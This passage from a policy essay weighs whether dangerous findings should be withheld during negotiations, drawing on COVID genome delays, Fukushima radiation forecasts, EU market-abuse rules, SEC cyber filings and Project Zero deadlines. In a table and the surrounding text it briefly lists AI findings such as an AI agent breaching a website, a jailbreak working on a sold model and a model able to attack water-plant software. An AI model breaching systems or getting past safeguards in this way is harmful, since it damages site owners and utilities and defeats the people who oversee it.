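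Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Its members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve then decided to publish them after five years. Members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals afterwards. Publicity made them more cautious rather than more combative, even with a five-year delay.

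Harden and Kirkland (2021), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, compared American state legislatures that had to follow open-meeting laws with those that were exempt, and used changes in the exemptions over time. They found that openness had no meaningful effect on how many laws legislatures passed, how late they finished budgets or how polarised they became, all of which should have been affected if openness prevented compromise. This may be because legislators can still talk privately in corridors, as diplomats can.

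Like the theory, all three studies are about whether outsiders can see the negotiators, so they say very little about publishing the water-plant report.

A laboratory experiment comes closer because it varied what the players knew about the danger itself. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg put people in groups of ten and gave each person money. If a group's contributions reached a certain total, it avoided a catastrophe that would cost every member dearly. When the players knew the exact total, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay within a wide range, contributions fell and the groups almost always failed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

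The players were volunteers playing for small sums, so the result may not apply to governments. But it fits the Geneva talks well. The 1958 experts had given both sides a shared figure of five kilotons, and the Nevada data replaced it with a disputed one.

### Which findings, and at which stage

The clearest harm in these cases came when the two sides were still drafting the treaty and a finding undermined a method they had already agreed to rely on. The same could happen in AI talks if two governments agreed to verify limits on AI training by counting chips, and an evaluator then discovered that a developer could hide a large training run from the count. The finding would reopen the question of how to verify the limits, and the side that preferred counting chips would suspect a trick.

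It would also be the worst finding to keep from the negotiators, because if the evaluator waits until they have signed, their agreement won't work. A defender of delay could ask, at most, that publication wait briefly while both delegations study the result in private, provided that both actually receive it.

Publishing findings that a danger exists does not appear to do comparable harm. The bird-flu result and the Hugging Face attack became public while officials were still deciding what rules to write, and probably gave them specific dangers to address. The water-plant finding also mostly shows that a danger exists. Publishing it would embarrass delegates who had agreed to report only incidents that cause serious harm, and might delay them if it came in the last days before signing. But they would still be able to check each other, and they could respond by adding a line about dangerous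 capabilities.

Defenders of delay expect publication to do the most damage in the last days before a binding agreement, but none of these cases tests that. The Geneva data came out more than four years before a treaty, the bird-flu rules involved no rival, and the AI agreements of 2026 were not binding.

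## What withholding has cost people outside the talks

While negotiators wait for a deal, people outside the talks still face the danger that a finding describes. Estimating how much a delay harms them requires knowing who could have acted on the finding, what they could have done, how much time they lost, and how much of the harm that followed they could have prevented. The last is the hardest to estimate because some of the harm would have happened anyway.

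In the water-plant example, the maker's repair is ready on 2 April and the company publishes on 20 April, so the lost time is 18 days. Suppose 500 utilities run an old version of the software that the maker no longer repairs, and a fifth of them would disconnect their controls from the internet if they read the report. If each of these has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of suffering a successful attack, the expected number of attacks that earlier publication would have prevented is

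500 × 0.2 × 18 × 0.0001 = 0.18

or about a one in six chance of at least one attack. The result depends heavily on the daily risk, which nobody knows. If only the developer has a model that can carry out the attack, and guards it well, the risk might be a hundredth as large and the 18 days would cost almost nothing. The risk would rise if the developer released the model or a rival caught up.

### The coronavirus genome

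In January 2020 Chinese laboratories decoded the new coronavirus within days, but the government kept them from publishing the result. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, collects the Associated Press's investigations of that month, which draw on internal documents, interviews and recordings of meetings at the World Health Organization (WHO). The main dates are:

- **2 January:** Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology has the full genome.
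- **3 January:** The National Health Commission, China's top medical agency, forbids laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) has its own sequence by then.
- **5 January:** A third government laboratory has the genome. So does Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai, which warns the commission that the virus is probably infectious.
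- **11 January:** Zhang's team publishes its sequence without permission.
- **12 January:** The three government laboratories publish theirs, and health authorities temporarily close Zhang's laboratory.

The world therefore waited nine days after the virus was first fully sequenced, and Chinese officials released their sequence a week after the third government laboratory had finished. Some of that time may have been spent checking results. Commission officials later said they had given the work to four state laboratories to get consistent results, according to the AP story *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Accuracy was a real concern because some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed chlamydia for the 2003 SARS outbreak. But by 7 January a team at Wuhan University had a sequence that matched Shi's, and it is hard to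 see what the remaining days added. Some people told the AP that China CDC researchers wanted to publish their own papers first.

Scientists abroad could have used the genome immediately. On 8 January officials at a Thai airport stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan, and by the next day Supaporn Wacharapluesadee's team at Chulalongkorn University had part of the virus's sequence. She spent the following day looking for a match, but China had published nothing to compare it with. When Zhang's sequence appeared, it matched hers completely.

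That delayed her by about two days. The WHO announced the Thai case on 13 January, and the news prompted leaders in Beijing to order a nationwide search for cases. By withholding the genome, China may therefore have delayed its own response.

Companies and laboratories could also have started making tests sooner. Germany had a test within days of the government's release on 12 January. An earlier release might have helped less in Wuhan, because the commission kept urging hospitals to buy kits from three companies that the China CDC had chosen, and many of those kits did not work properly.

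About 600 people caught the virus in the week before the government released the genome, roughly tripling the total. Not all of those infections can be blamed on the missing genome, since publishing a sequence does not directly stop people from infecting each other. Kang's collection cites two larger estimates of the harm from delay, but both concern earlier action in general and don't isolate the effect of the genome. One paper found that warning the public a week sooner could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, and another study estimated an 86% reduction if officials had intervened two weeks sooner.

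#### A warning that stayed inside the government

The estimate of two-thirds better fits a different delay, the six days between a confidential warning to health officials and a public one. On 14 January the head of the commission told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The China CDC went to its highest emergency level the next day, and the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked as not for public disclosure. President Xi warned the public on 20 January.

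The officials were notified but the public was not, and the officials used the time to prepare. Hospitals opened fever clinics and the authorities distributed test kits. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, thought six days was "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, pointed out that a premature alarm can damage health officials' credibility.

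But in those six days Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, millions set off for the Lunar New Year holiday, and more than 3,000 people caught the virus. Hospital staff had been told to wear protective clothing, but nobody had told the banquet guests they had a reason to stay at home, which they could have done without special training or equipment.

The political calendar may have played a part. China's two biggest political meetings of the year were due in March, and the teleconference memo makes social stability a priority ahead of them. Daniel Mattingly, a Yale political scientist, guessed that leaders "wanted to let it play out a little more". The documents do not give a reason for the six days.

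#### The WHO's public praise

The WHO came closer to keeping silent for the sake of diplomacy that January. It publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" while its officials complained privately that they could not get the data they needed to judge how easily the virus spread. The recordings suggest that they praised China to get more information from it, and that they worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble.

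The worry was reasonable, because the WHO cannot investigate an outbreak in a country that refuses to let it in. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a professor of global health, told the AP that China might have expelled the WHO if it had pushed too hard. The WHO also refused to let China approve information before it went to other governments. At the end of January, after the WHO's director-general visited Beijing, China agreed to accept a team of international experts.

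Even so, the genome came out because Zhang defied an order, and there is no sign that the praise contributed. China took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. There is no way to know whether public criticism would have led China to share more or, as several experts feared, less. But the praise gave other governments a misleading picture of how much the WHO knew, and Kamradt-Scott thought the episode had damaged the organisation's credibility.

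Zhang's punishment may also have done harm. A later AP investigation, published as ABC News' *Toxic*, found that health officials in Beijing had closed one sequencing scientist's laboratory as early as 6 January. Researchers who see this happen will presumably hesitate before publishing the next genome.

### The radiation forecasts at Fukushima

The time lost at Fukushima in March 2011 is better counted in hours. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, that forecast where the wind would carry radiation from a damaged nuclear plant. It was supposed to receive data on how much radiation the reactors were releasing, but the data never arrived, so operators ran it every hour assuming a release of one unit. The resulting maps showed which way the radiation would go but not how large a dose people would get.

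The SPEEDI forecast maps went to government agencies. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* compares them with later readings from radiation monitors. After an explosion at about 6 a.m. on 15 March, the nuclear regulator's emergency centre asked for a forecast and had one by 6:51. The map showed contamination to the north-west. At 9 p.m., some 14 hours later, a monitor at Namie, to the north-north-west, recorded 32 microsieverts an hour, hundreds of times the normal background level. Chino concludes that officials had enough time to take precautions for people in that direction.

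Residents did not get the forecast maps, and some fled to places where the radiation was higher (*SPEEDI report deepens suspicions*, The Japan Times, 2012). The agencies later put the forecasts on their websites, but by then the cloud had passed, and the map for 15 March could no longer help anyone decide which way to drive.

The official inquiries disagree about how much the maps would have helped. The government's committee of inquiry, ICANPS, concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* that towns and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to evacuate if they had received the forecasts. An independent commission and the government, in its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, also thought officials should have used SPEEDI. But according to Chino, a fourth inquiry, by a commission of the Japanese parliament, judged that SPEEDI had limited value for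 evacuation decisions and recommended better radiation monitoring instead.

Chino sides with the first group, though he worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed the system. His comparison also partly supports the sceptics, because it showed that the hourly forecasts were often off by two or three hours and failed on calm mornings. A family that left at the wrong hour because of such an error could have driven into the cloud. Still, the families who fled to more contaminated places had no forecast, and a rough one would probably have helped them.

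The clearest harm from withholding the forecasts is that some families were exposed to radiation they could have avoided. The total harm is difficult to quantify. International House of Japan (2026) reports that nobody died from direct exposure to radiation, but that 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture were related to the earthquake and the evacuation, which displaced 160,000 people at its peak. Those deaths are not a measure of the harm from withholding. If anything, they suggest that alarming people can be dangerous, since a map that frightened more people into leaving might have led to more deaths, though one that kept people from moving twice might have prevented some.

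ICANPS found that officials had assumed SPEEDI was useless without data from the reactors, and that nobody had settled who should publish its maps if the local emergency centre failed. When the education and science ministry, which ran the system, later examined its own conduct, it could not establish whether its staff had discussed releasing the forecasts. Nobody withheld the maps to protect a negotiation, but a holder that tells only the government runs a similar risk, because it relies on someone there to recognise what the finding is useful for. In the water-plant example, the official who takes the company's call on 3 March may decide that a test in a simulated plant is too incomplete to pass on.

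### When waiting reduces harm

The genome and the radiation maps were of little use to anyone who wanted to hurt people, but a report on a software flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. A short delay for repairs can therefore reduce harm, but secrecy also slows the repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examines how quickly software companies released patches (repairs) for known flaws, and whether public disclosure affected their speed. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

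Suppose a company has a 1% chance each day of finishing a patch while the flaw is secret, and a 2.5% chance once it is public. After 30 days it will have fixed about 26% of secret flaws and 53% of public ones. Publication cuts the average wait for a patch from 100 days to 40. The data are more than 15 years old and come from ordinary software, so the ratio may not hold for a company that makes controls for water plants or trains AI models.

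Whether to keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready then depends on how active attackers are in each case. Let *s* be the expected harm per day while the flaw is secret and *a* the expected harm per day once it is public but unrepaired. With the average waits above, secrecy does less harm if

100*s* < 40*a*

which means that *s* must be less than 40% of *a*. This will often be true, because most attackers do not find flaws by themselves. It is less likely if someone is already exploiting the flaw, or if users can protect themselves once they know about it, since that lowers *a*. The calculation also assumes that users install the patch as soon as it exists.

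Someone with a dangerous finding about an AI system can get some of the benefits of both publishing and withholding by telling the system's maker privately and setting a publication date, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act quickly, while attackers have to wait until then for the details.

None of this helps justify withholding the finding from 2 to 20 April. The maker has finished its patch by 2 April, and a diplomatic meeting does nothing for utilities running old software that the maker will never patch. Their risk on 19 April is at least as high as on 2 April, and it may be higher because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to work out the flaw. Utilities that could install the patch may also put it off if nobody has told them how serious the flaw is.

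### Which AI findings outsiders can act on

A delay harms outsiders most when they could act on the finding and are in danger until they do. AI findings vary greatly in this respect.

| Finding | Who outside the developer could act | What they could do | How the cost of waiting builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent has breached a website | The site's owner and users; owners of similar sites | Close the hole, change passwords, search their logs | Daily, from the breach |
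| A model has found an unrepaired software flaw | The software's maker and users | Repair it, or disconnect the system | Daily, though early publication also helps attackers |
| A jailbreak works on a model already on sale | Businesses whose products use the model | Add their own filters, or switch models | Daily, while the model is in use |
| An unreleased model can carry out attacks unaided | Operators of likely targets | Strengthen defences in advance | Slowly, then quickly once such models are available |
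| A model is a certain number of months behind the frontier | Legislators, negotiators and voters | Change a rule, or their view of it | Suddenly, when somebody makes the decision |

When a website has been breached, notifying its owner brings most of the benefit. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and during that time the portal's owner could not check for damage. Publication still helps owners of other sites with the same weakness check their own logs.

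A finding about a model's general level of capability rarely gives a water utility or a website owner anything specific to do. It is mainly useful for deciding on rules, so the harm from delaying it depends on when the decision is made. If the delegations are going to sign an agreement on 12 April, publishing on 5 April instead of 2 April gives them three fewer days to consider the finding. Delaying publication until the talks end means the finding cannot inform that agreement at all.

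Defenders of delay have two good answers to this. Whoever holds the finding can brief both delegations in private, in which case the loss falls only on legislators and members of the public who might have pressed for different terms. Many talks, including the US–China dialogue, are also held in rounds, so a finding that misses one round can inform the next. The loss lasts longer with a treaty or a statute, because governments seldom reopen these quickly.

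The finding might have changed nothing anyway, since policymakers had visibly taken up only about one in five of the adverse findings in the Belfer Center's study. Delaying a capability finding will therefore often do the public no detectable harm, but will occasionally deprive it of a better law.

The distinction is not always clear. The assessment of Kimi K3 was about general cyber capability, but small businesses with weak defences could also use it as a warning. The water-plant finding reveals both a flaw, which utilities can act on at once, and what AI models can now do, which matters mainly to the delegations. Utilities need to know about the flaw even if a diplomat has a good reason to want the information about AI capabilities withheld until after 12 April.

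## How other fields permit a delay and limit it

Some people who could accept a short delay in publishing a finding still oppose any rule that allows one, because they expect the delay to grow. In 2012, bird-flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted 369 days. Financial regulators, software security teams, courts and statisticians all have rules on when someone may hold information back, and their experience shows which limits work.

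### Price-sensitive news in the EU

A company with shares on an EU stock market must publish *inside information* as soon as possible. This is precise information about the company that is not public and would probably have a significant effect on its share price. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) lets the company delay publication under certain conditions, in most cases without anyone's permission.

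Negotiations were long a standard reason to delay disclosure, but the practice caused trouble. *Inside Information in Protracted Processes after the Listing Act* (Ferrarini and Gargantini, 2026) describes a dispute over the carmaker Daimler. After a general meeting in April 2005, Daimler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, discussed leaving early with the chairman of the supervisory board. More board members learned of the plan in June and July, and the company began drafting a press release. The public heard only after the supervisory board approved the change on 28 July, and the share price then rose sharply. Markus Geltl and other investors who had sold their shares before the announcement sued. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an intermediate step, and not only the final decision, could count as inside information.

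Since an amendment took effect on 5 June 2026, a company no longer has to publish the intermediate steps of a *protracted process*, only the final event. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) describes such a process as a series of actions or decisions, spread over time, that the company must at least partly carry out itself. A company in merger talks therefore no longer has to justify a delay, because its duty to publish does not begin until, for example, the board approves the merger.

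The exemption covers the progress of the talks, but not every fact that could affect them. If a factory burns down during merger talks, the fire is a separate event, and the company must disclose it or meet the conditions for a delay. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) confirms in its *Consultation Paper on MAR Guidelines* (2026) that the ordinary rules on delay still apply to one-off events. A dangerous capability that an evaluator confirms shortly before a summit is more like the fire than like a step in the negotiations.

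To delay news of a one-off event, a company must now meet three conditions:

1. Immediate publication would probably harm the company's legitimate interests.
2. The information does not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same matter.
3. The company can keep the information confidential.

Before June, the second condition was that the delay must not be likely to mislead the public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Market Abuse* (2026) reports that British law keeps this older test. The new test seems weaker, because a company that has never mentioned a problem has no earlier statement for it to contradict. The company may therefore be able to stay silent while investors draw the wrong conclusion.

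#### Which interests count

ESMA gives examples of legitimate interests in guidelines that it finished revising in October 2026. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdog expands guidance on delayed company disclosures* (2026) lists the additions, which include a public authority's request for secrecy, a need to gather more information, and a risk of losing business if commercially sensitive details come out. ESMA says companies should read all the grounds narrowly, but a company can also put forward a reason that is not listed.

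ESMA's consultation paper limits the second of these grounds. A company that has suffered a cyberattack may take time to collect data about it, but it must have objective and verifiable grounds for doing so and must work promptly. It must publish as soon as investors can properly assess the event, even if its investigation is unfinished and further details will come later.

Delays requested by public authorities are harder to limit. K&L Gates' *Investment Management Client Alert October 2026* (2026) explains that this ground for delay covers orders from authorities both inside and outside the EU. The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises ESMA, pointed out in *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Consultation Paper on MAR Guidelines* (2026) that some secrecy orders have no end date. It wanted ESMA to make clear that a company must keep checking whether the order still applies, and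 must publish as soon as it lapses. That would stop a company from using an expired order to justify further delay, but publication could still be delayed indefinitely if the authority never lifted the order.

One ground for delay still protects negotiations. A company in grave and imminent financial danger may stay silent about its condition if publication would jeopardise talks on a rescue. This is the closest parallel in MAR to holding back an AI finding while diplomats negotiate, because the company is withholding a fact that could wreck the talks. The stakeholder group defended the exception, arguing that publication could itself cause the collapse, for example by setting off a bank run or a panic among creditors. FESE (2026), the federation of European stock exchanges, warned that companies might misread the exception as permission to hide bad financial news in general, at great cost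 to investors.

ESMA kept the exception but narrowed it. According to Legal 500's *Revised MAR Guidelines On Delayed Disclosure Of Inside Information* (2026), the company must be actively pursuing concrete measures to restore its finances, and a fall in profits alone does not qualify. A government seeking the same treatment for a summit would have to show that publication would probably destroy the deal, not just make the delegates uncomfortable.

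#### What ends the delay

MAR sets no maximum number of days for a delay. A company must publish when its reason for waiting ends, or as soon as possible after the information stops being confidential. A rumour triggers the duty to publish if it explicitly concerns the information and is accurate enough to show that somebody has leaked it. The same applies to the intermediate steps of a negotiation. A company no longer has to announce merger talks, for example, but it must do so if accurate news of them leaks.

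Until then, the public is not even told that the company is withholding something. After publishing, the company must tell its national regulator that it delayed and explain in writing how it met the conditions, although some countries require the explanation only if the regulator requests it. Under guidance from BaFin, the German financial regulator, a company may never have to publish the information or tell the regulator about it if the information loses its relevance during a lawful delay.

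The rule is stricter for banks. A bank that wants to delay disclosing a liquidity problem to protect the financial system must first get its regulator's consent. If the regulator refuses, the bank must publish immediately. A regulator that consents must check at least once a week that the reasons for the delay still hold.

#### How companies have used it

The best evidence on how delays work in practice comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined 1,610 delays that companies reported between July 2016 and November 2018. Companies held back unscheduled financial news, such as profit warnings, for an average of 21 days, and scheduled results for 17. The FCA's *Review of Delayed Disclosure of Inside Information* (2020) calls this surprising, because companies have good grounds to hold scheduled results until the planned date and few grounds to delay a profit warning.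 Unscheduled news also tended to move share prices much more, so some of the longest delays were for the news that mattered most to investors.

These averages cover only the delays that companies reported, and about a quarter of companies had reported any. Companies issued 3,132 trading statements in the period and reported a delay for 49 of them. Perhaps they published nearly everything at once, but the FCA was also concerned that many did not recognise inside information or did not know they had to report a delay. German companies reported delays fairly often. In 2016 they published 1,755 announcements and reported 403 delays, according to BaFin's *Ad hoc disclosures and managers' transactions*, and BaFin's figures for 2017 show 484 delays.

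A secret also gives insiders a chance to profit. Euronext's *Delayed disclosure of inside information leads to insider dealing* describes a European biotech company that unlawfully held back two pieces of bad news. One person passed the news on, another traded on it, and regulators punished both of them and the company. Euronext sells compliance services and does not name the company, so the case is only an illustration. It fits Ferrarini and Gargantini's argument that, because the 2026 amendment gives companies more room to withhold information, enforcing the existing ban on trading on it becomes even more important.

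### Cyber incidents at American companies

The American rule on cyber incidents limits how long disclosure can be delayed and doesn't leave that decision to the company. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important.

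A company can postpone the filing under this rule only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the danger must come from the disclosure itself, so even a very serious attack does not qualify for a delay if announcing it would do no further harm.

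The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30 if the risk continues, and a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances, for national security alone. After these 120 days the company needs an order from the SEC. The grounds become narrower as the delay gets longer, and each extension requires a new decision, without which the company has to publish.

AT&T was the first company known to have used the provision. It learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The records showed which numbers nearly all of its mobile customers had called or texted over about six months in 2022, but not the content of the calls or texts. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and a second one on 5 June. AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 12 weeks after learning of the hacker's claim.

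AT&T stayed within the cap, publishing without needing the final 60 days. It is harder to judge whether the delay was justified, because neither AT&T nor the department published the detailed reasons. The FBI said only that the parties had discussed risks to national security and public safety and had shared information that helped its investigation. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that the FBI had warned its agents that the stolen records might include their own calls, which could expose informants. If so, there was a strong reason to keep the theft secret for a while. But nearly all of AT&T's customers did not know during those 12 weeks that a criminal might know whom they had been calling.

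The network equipment company F5 had a reason for delay that outsiders could check more easily. In August 2025 it discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen source code and details of flaws it had not yet repaired. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October and released repairs with it, so customers could act the same day.

Neither delay concerned a negotiation, and the rule does not mention diplomacy. But the Attorney General serves the President, and an administration in talks might decide that almost any embarrassing disclosure endangers national security. The rule's only safeguards against this are the time limits and the SEC's role at the end. The rule also has no equivalent of MAR's rumour clause, so a leak does not automatically end the delay.

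### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, shows that a deadline can work without a government. The team reports each flaw privately to the company or project that maintains the software (the *vendor*) and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway. Otherwise, it waits until 30 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it. The deadline drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

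In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft manager complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". The following month Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a fix. This gave vendors some flexibility but kept the limit on delay, since a vendor that needs six more months gets no grace period.

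Most vendors meet the deadline. Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had sent them under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, or 93%. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline may not explain all of the improvement, because vendors also got better at releasing fixes in general.

The biggest overrun involved Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors. Project Zero told the chip makers about Spectre on 1 June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The team's policy allows it to move its 90-day deadline in extreme circumstances, and the need to repair most of the world's computers arguably qualified. The exception had no cap. Journalists and outside programmers worked out much of the story from unusual changes to the Linux operating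 system, and publication came on 3 January, six days early but 216 days after Project Zero's report. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

Until July 2025, outsiders learned of a flaw only when the vendor released a fix or the 90-day deadline passed. That month Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product it concerns, and when the 90 days end. It gives no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's software into their own products. A phone maker, for instance, may depend on another company's graphics driver and need to prepare to pass on the fix.

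This is a deferral notice in actual use, and it puts pressure on the holder as well as informing the public. Because anyone can see the date, Project Zero would have to explain itself if the date passed and it had published nothing. The team conceded when it announced the trial that some vendors will get unwelcome attention for a flaw that only they can repair. Attackers also learn which product to examine, though the name alone helps them little when the product is as large as Windows.

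### Judges who asked what harm publication would do

In April 2017 the British government asked a court for a delay very similar to the one that supporters of waiting want. The High Court had already ruled that the government's plan to reduce illegal levels of nitrogen dioxide was inadequate, and had ordered a new draft by 24 April. On 18 April the prime minister, Theresa May, called a general election for 8 June. The government then asked to postpone the draft until 30 June, citing *purdah*, the convention that officials avoid controversial announcements before an election.

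In *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, Mr Justice Garnham refused to allow the delay. He held that purdah is a convention, not a law, so it could not override the government's legal duties or the court's order. He also gave weight to the danger to public health. At the time, the government estimated that nitrogen dioxide was linked to about 23,500 deaths a year.

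He did allow a delay until 9 May, so that the draft would not be published just before the local elections on 4 May. The government had asked for 67 days and got 15. It published the draft after 11 days, on 5 May, and the final plan in July. The same judge found parts of the plan unlawful the next year, but voters could read the draft before the general election. The judge could keep the delay short because he had set the original date himself.

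The EU's courts have dealt with cases in which officials wanted to withhold documents while still making a decision or negotiating. A 2001 EU regulation gives the public a right to see the documents of EU institutions, with exceptions. One exception covers documents whose release would seriously undermine a decision an institution has not yet made, unless an overriding public interest requires release. Another protects international relations and has no such override. An exception lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it, and normally for no more than 30 years.

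In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), an environmental group had asked the European Commission for two draft studies of the likely effects of possible environmental laws. The Commission refused, arguing that it could presume that releasing any such study before it made a proposal would harm its decision-making. The Court of Justice rejected that presumption. It said these studies form part of the basis for legislation, and citizens need to see the information in them while they can still influence the outcome. The Commission could still withhold a particular study, but it had to explain how releasing that study would do harm.

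*Council v In 't Veld* (2014) arose from a 2009 request by Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, for a legal opinion about negotiations with the United States on access to European bank-transfer data. The Council of the EU released only parts of the opinion. The lower court accepted that the Council could withhold passages on the content of the planned agreement and the EU's aims in the talks, but ruled that it could not withhold legal analysis merely because the analysis concerned the talks. The Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal. An institution has to show how releasing a document could specifically and actually harm the interest it wants to protect, and the risk has to be reasonably foreseeable.

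The distinction between a delegation's aims and other information makes sense for AI too. A government's fallback position loses its value if the other side reads it. A model's ability to break into a water plant is not part of any party's negotiating position, though it may affect all of them.

Both EU cases also show that courts can be slow. In 't Veld won in July 2014, almost five years after her request and nearly four years after the agreement on bank data had come into force. ClientEarth waited more than four years for its ruling. These judgments help later applicants, but they came too late to inform the decisions the original applicants cared about. The air-quality case took days because a date and a court order already existed when the government asked for more time.

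### Statistics with a date fixed in advance

British statisticians avoid most arguments about timing by choosing the date before anyone knows the result. The 2018 edition of the code of practice for official statistics asks departments to keep a 12-month calendar of upcoming releases and to announce the exact day at least four weeks ahead where they can. The senior statistician in each department, rather than a minister, decides the timing. If the date changes, the department must announce the change promptly and say why.

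On 26 May 2016, four weeks before the referendum on leaving the EU, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its quarterly migration figures as scheduled. They put net migration in 2015 at 333,000, more than three times the government's target, and gave the campaign to leave one of its main arguments. Ministers who wanted to stay in the EU would presumably have preferred to see the figures in July, but they could not choose the date.

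Politicians have broken the rules by publishing early as well as by wanting to publish late. In December 2008 the government released favourable figures on knife crime before statisticians had finished checking them, and against their advice. Sir Michael Scholar, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, which independently oversees official statistics, publicly called the release "premature, irregular and selective". The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, apologised to Parliament. The authority could not fine anyone, so the penalty was embarrassment, which seems to have been enough in that case.

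Early access for officials also creates a risk of leaks. The law allows some ministers and civil servants to see certain figures up to 24 hours before the public. In 2017 an analysis for the *Wall Street Journal* found that shortly before important British figures came out, the pound tended to move in the direction the figures would justify. This suggested, but did not prove, that somebody was trading on leaks. The ONS ended early access to its own statistics that summer. People would have far longer to leak an AI finding that was held back for weeks.

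A fixed publication date still allows delays for accuracy. In August 2025 the ONS postponed its retail sales figures by two weeks to check their quality, and announced the new date at the same time. Many people complained, but they knew why the figures were delayed and when they would be published.

### Which limits need a regulator or a court

Under MAR, a company starts the delay in secret and judges its own reasons, so the main restraint is the prospect that a regulator will investigate later. BaFin can fine companies for publishing late, and when it investigates, it considers whether they used the exceptions properly. Investors can also sue, as Geltl did, because they can calculate how much money a late announcement cost them. A water utility would struggle to calculate its loss from an 18-day delay. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act assigns any authority to review why a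 developer published a finding late.

The American rule depends on an official who can refuse a delay and an agency that can punish a company for not filing. A government testing body could take the official's role for AI, but it may answer to one of the governments negotiating the policy. Copying the 30-day periods would be easier than finding an equivalent of the official who grants them. Even then, someone has to publish the finding when the delay ends, and a developer that controls it may not.

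Judges can enforce only legal duties that already exist. ClientEarth won in 2017 because legislation required an air-quality plan and a court had set the date, and the EU cases relied on a statutory right to see documents. Nobody has a general right to see a company's safety tests, so an outsider who wanted an unpublished finding would usually have no legal grounds to sue.

Project Zero can enforce its 90-day deadline without a regulator or a court because it holds the report and can publish without the vendor's consent. An AI evaluator whose contract lets the developer block publication could announce the same deadline but not enforce it. Any organisation can announce publication dates in advance, as British statisticians do, but the statisticians are also backed by legislation and an independent authority when a minister objects.

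| Rule | Reason for delay | Who decides | Longest delay | What ends it early | What the public hears meanwhile | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR, ordinary companies | Harm to the company's legitimate interests | The company | No fixed limit | A leak, an accurate rumour, or the end of the reason | Nothing | Explanation to the regulator after publication, in some countries only on request |
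| MAR, banks | Danger to the bank and the financial system | The bank, with its regulator's consent | No fixed limit, but weekly review | A leak, or a finding that the conditions no longer hold | Nothing | Evidence to the regulator before the delay |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | The US Attorney General | 120 days, then only by SEC order | No automatic trigger for a leak | Nothing | Written notice to the SEC before the delay; detailed reasons can stay secret |
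| Project Zero | Time to repair a flaw and install the repair | Project Zero | 90 days for a repair, plus up to 14 days' grace; 30 more days for details after a timely repair; longer in extreme circumstances | An early repair; active attacks cut the deadline to 7 days | Since 2025, the vendor, the product and the deadline | Dated public reports |
| *ClientEarth v Defra* (2017) | Elections | A judge | 15 days granted, 67 requested | The government published 4 days before the new deadline | The ruling and the new date | Arguments in court before the delay |
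| EU access to documents | Serious harm to an unfinished decision, or harm to international relations | The institution, subject to the courts | As long as the content justifies it, normally up to 30 years | The end of the risk, or a court ruling | The applicant receives a refusal with reasons | Proof of specific, foreseeable harm if the applicant sues |
| UK official statistics | Mainly quality problems | The senior statistician | No fixed limit | Completion of the checks | The change of date and the reason | Public explanation when the date changes |

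## A limited deferral rule for AI findings, worked through

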